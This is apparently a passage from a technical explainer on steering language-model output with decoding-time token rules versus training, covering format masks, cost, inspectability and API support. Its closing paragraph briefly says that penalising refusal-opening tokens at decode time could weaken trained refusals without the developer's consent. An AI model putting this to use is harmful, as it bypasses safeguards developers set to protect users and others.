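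Models that can write JSON without a mask seem to lose less performance when they have to follow a format. Three of the four closed models did no worse when the prompt asked for one. Their developers have probably trained them heavily on structured output, which would explain the result. But the closed models may simply be better in general, and the experiment can't rule this out because it doesn't compare the same model before and after such training.

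The mask can also fail badly on a capable model. With JSON, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy changed by no more than about four points on any of the three tests. When the mask enforced XML, the model's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, whereas asking for XML without the mask lowered it by less than three.

Much depends on whether the format leaves room to reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on hard mathematics problems:

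| How the model had to answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Free text with a chain of thought | 60% |
| Any valid JSON, enforced by OpenAI | 51% |
| A detailed JSON format, requested in the prompt | 34% |
| A forced function call | 10% |

The drop from 60% to 51% was not statistically significant. In the forced function call, the model had to fill in the function's inputs straight away, and in practice it wrote no reasoning first. Its median answer had 328 tokens instead of 752. A rule that makes the first token an opening bracket can do the same harm, unless the format has a field for reasoning.

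Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely and applying the mask only to the final answer. This worked either with a second request that only reformats the answer or with a model that thinks before it responds. The prompt also needs to mention the format. They left out masking with prompts that didn't mention it because the output was incoherent.

### Cost, data and control

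The practical differences depend on the kind of rule as well as the kind of training:

| | Fixed token scores | Backtracking sampler | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work while writing | One addition per scored token | About 3 to 25 times the running time, with 1,000 to 8,000 phrases | None |
| Work beforehand | Writing and testing the rules | Building a list of phrases | A training run |
| Examples needed | A few dozen prompts for testing | About 2,000 sample stories for an automatic list | About 1,000 responses for LIMA, or pairs from the sampler for FTPO |
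| Removing one rule | Delete a line | Delete a line | Train again |

Fixed scores add very little computation compared with the billions of operations a model performs for each token. The sampler's extra computation can be justified for a few thousand stories but hardly for millions, since at that scale a single training run soon requires less. A developer can also combine the two by trying out a list of phrases with the sampler and training it into the weights only once it works.

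Training achieves more than decoding rules when the goal is broad. The three-rule adapter won 24.4% of its comparisons with an instruction-tuned model, while a model trained on responses without instructions won 43.3%. For a narrow goal, such as never using a particular symbol, banning the symbol during decoding works perfectly and needs no training examples.

Decoding rules and training can both be reversed as long as someone keeps the original weights, but rules can also be changed one at a time. If a list of 8,000 phrases bans a useful word, someone can delete that entry and restart the program. Fixing the same mistake in a trained model requires another round of training.

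Hand-written rules are also easier to inspect. Anyone can read the adapter's 15 tokens and calculate how each score changes the odds. FTPO's list of phrases is just as readable, but the change to the weights isn't, and Paech and colleagues found its effect on general knowledge only by testing for it. Reading a rule doesn't reveal all its consequences either. For example, a reader can't tell from a ban on "Elara" that "Hemlock" will be the most common replacement.

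A token rule's biggest weakness is that it ignores meaning. It gives "tapestry" the same score in a cliché and in a history of weaving. Training can take context into account, because the network computes each logit from the whole text so far. For example, training can make "Elara" rare as a default choice without stopping the model from using the name when the user has supplied it.

### Who can still apply a token rule

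Customers of a commercial model can apply only the token rules that its interface accepts.

OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* still documents the per-token bias and lists models up to the GPT-6 generation, but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and its documentation from the GPT-5 period listed token biases, both repetition penalties, temperature and log-probabilities as unsupported with reasoning models. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that gives the same reason for the lack of log-probabilities. Developers therefore have to check which settings each model supports.

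Even where OpenAI accepts a bias, the bias stays fixed for the whole response. A user could reproduce the adapter's list of 15 scores and approximate its repetition rule with a presence penalty of 1.5. They could not implement the EOS rule in a single request, because its score has to grow with every token. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that customers cannot see the raw chain of thought, so they could not check how a rule changed it.

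Hard constraints have remained in wider use than soft ones. OpenAI lets customers supply a JSON schema and, for some tools, a grammar or regular expression that the tool's input must match. OpenAI enforces these constraints on its own servers, so customers don't modify the logits themselves.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found a way to multiply distributions without any logits at all. The model first writes a story with blanks for the names. It then proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each. A program multiplies each stated probability by

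$$e^{-\lambda s}$$

where $s$ measures how often those names have already appeared and $\lambda$ sets the strength. After rescaling, the program draws one set. This is a product of a model's distribution and a hand-written rule, with sets of names in place of tokens.

A stricter version, which rejects names above a fixed frequency, cut the chance that two characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%, but used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary writing. Most of the reduction came from asking for several proposals, which alone reduced repeated names by 89% on average. The strict rule raised that figure to 95%.

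Three readers who did not know which method produced each story showed no clear preference between this version and ordinary writing. They favoured the new method on names in six of the eight comparisons with a majority verdict, but favoured ordinary writing on creativity in seven of ten. With so few comparisons, these differences could easily be due to chance. A reader of one story also cannot know that thousands of others have a heroine called Elara.

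### Whom a rule binds

A decoding rule works only when the decoder applies it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can apply the rule to every customer. If it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can easily bypass the rule by using a different decoder. Training changes the weights themselves, so a model trained with FTPO avoids the phrases it was trained to avoid in any program that runs it.

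Trained behaviour is harder to remove than a decoding rule, but anyone with the weights can train the model again. A person who controls the decoder can also use rules to counteract trained behaviour. For example, penalties on the words that open a refusal, like those in the three-rule adapter, could weaken the refusals a developer trained into a model, without the developer's consent.
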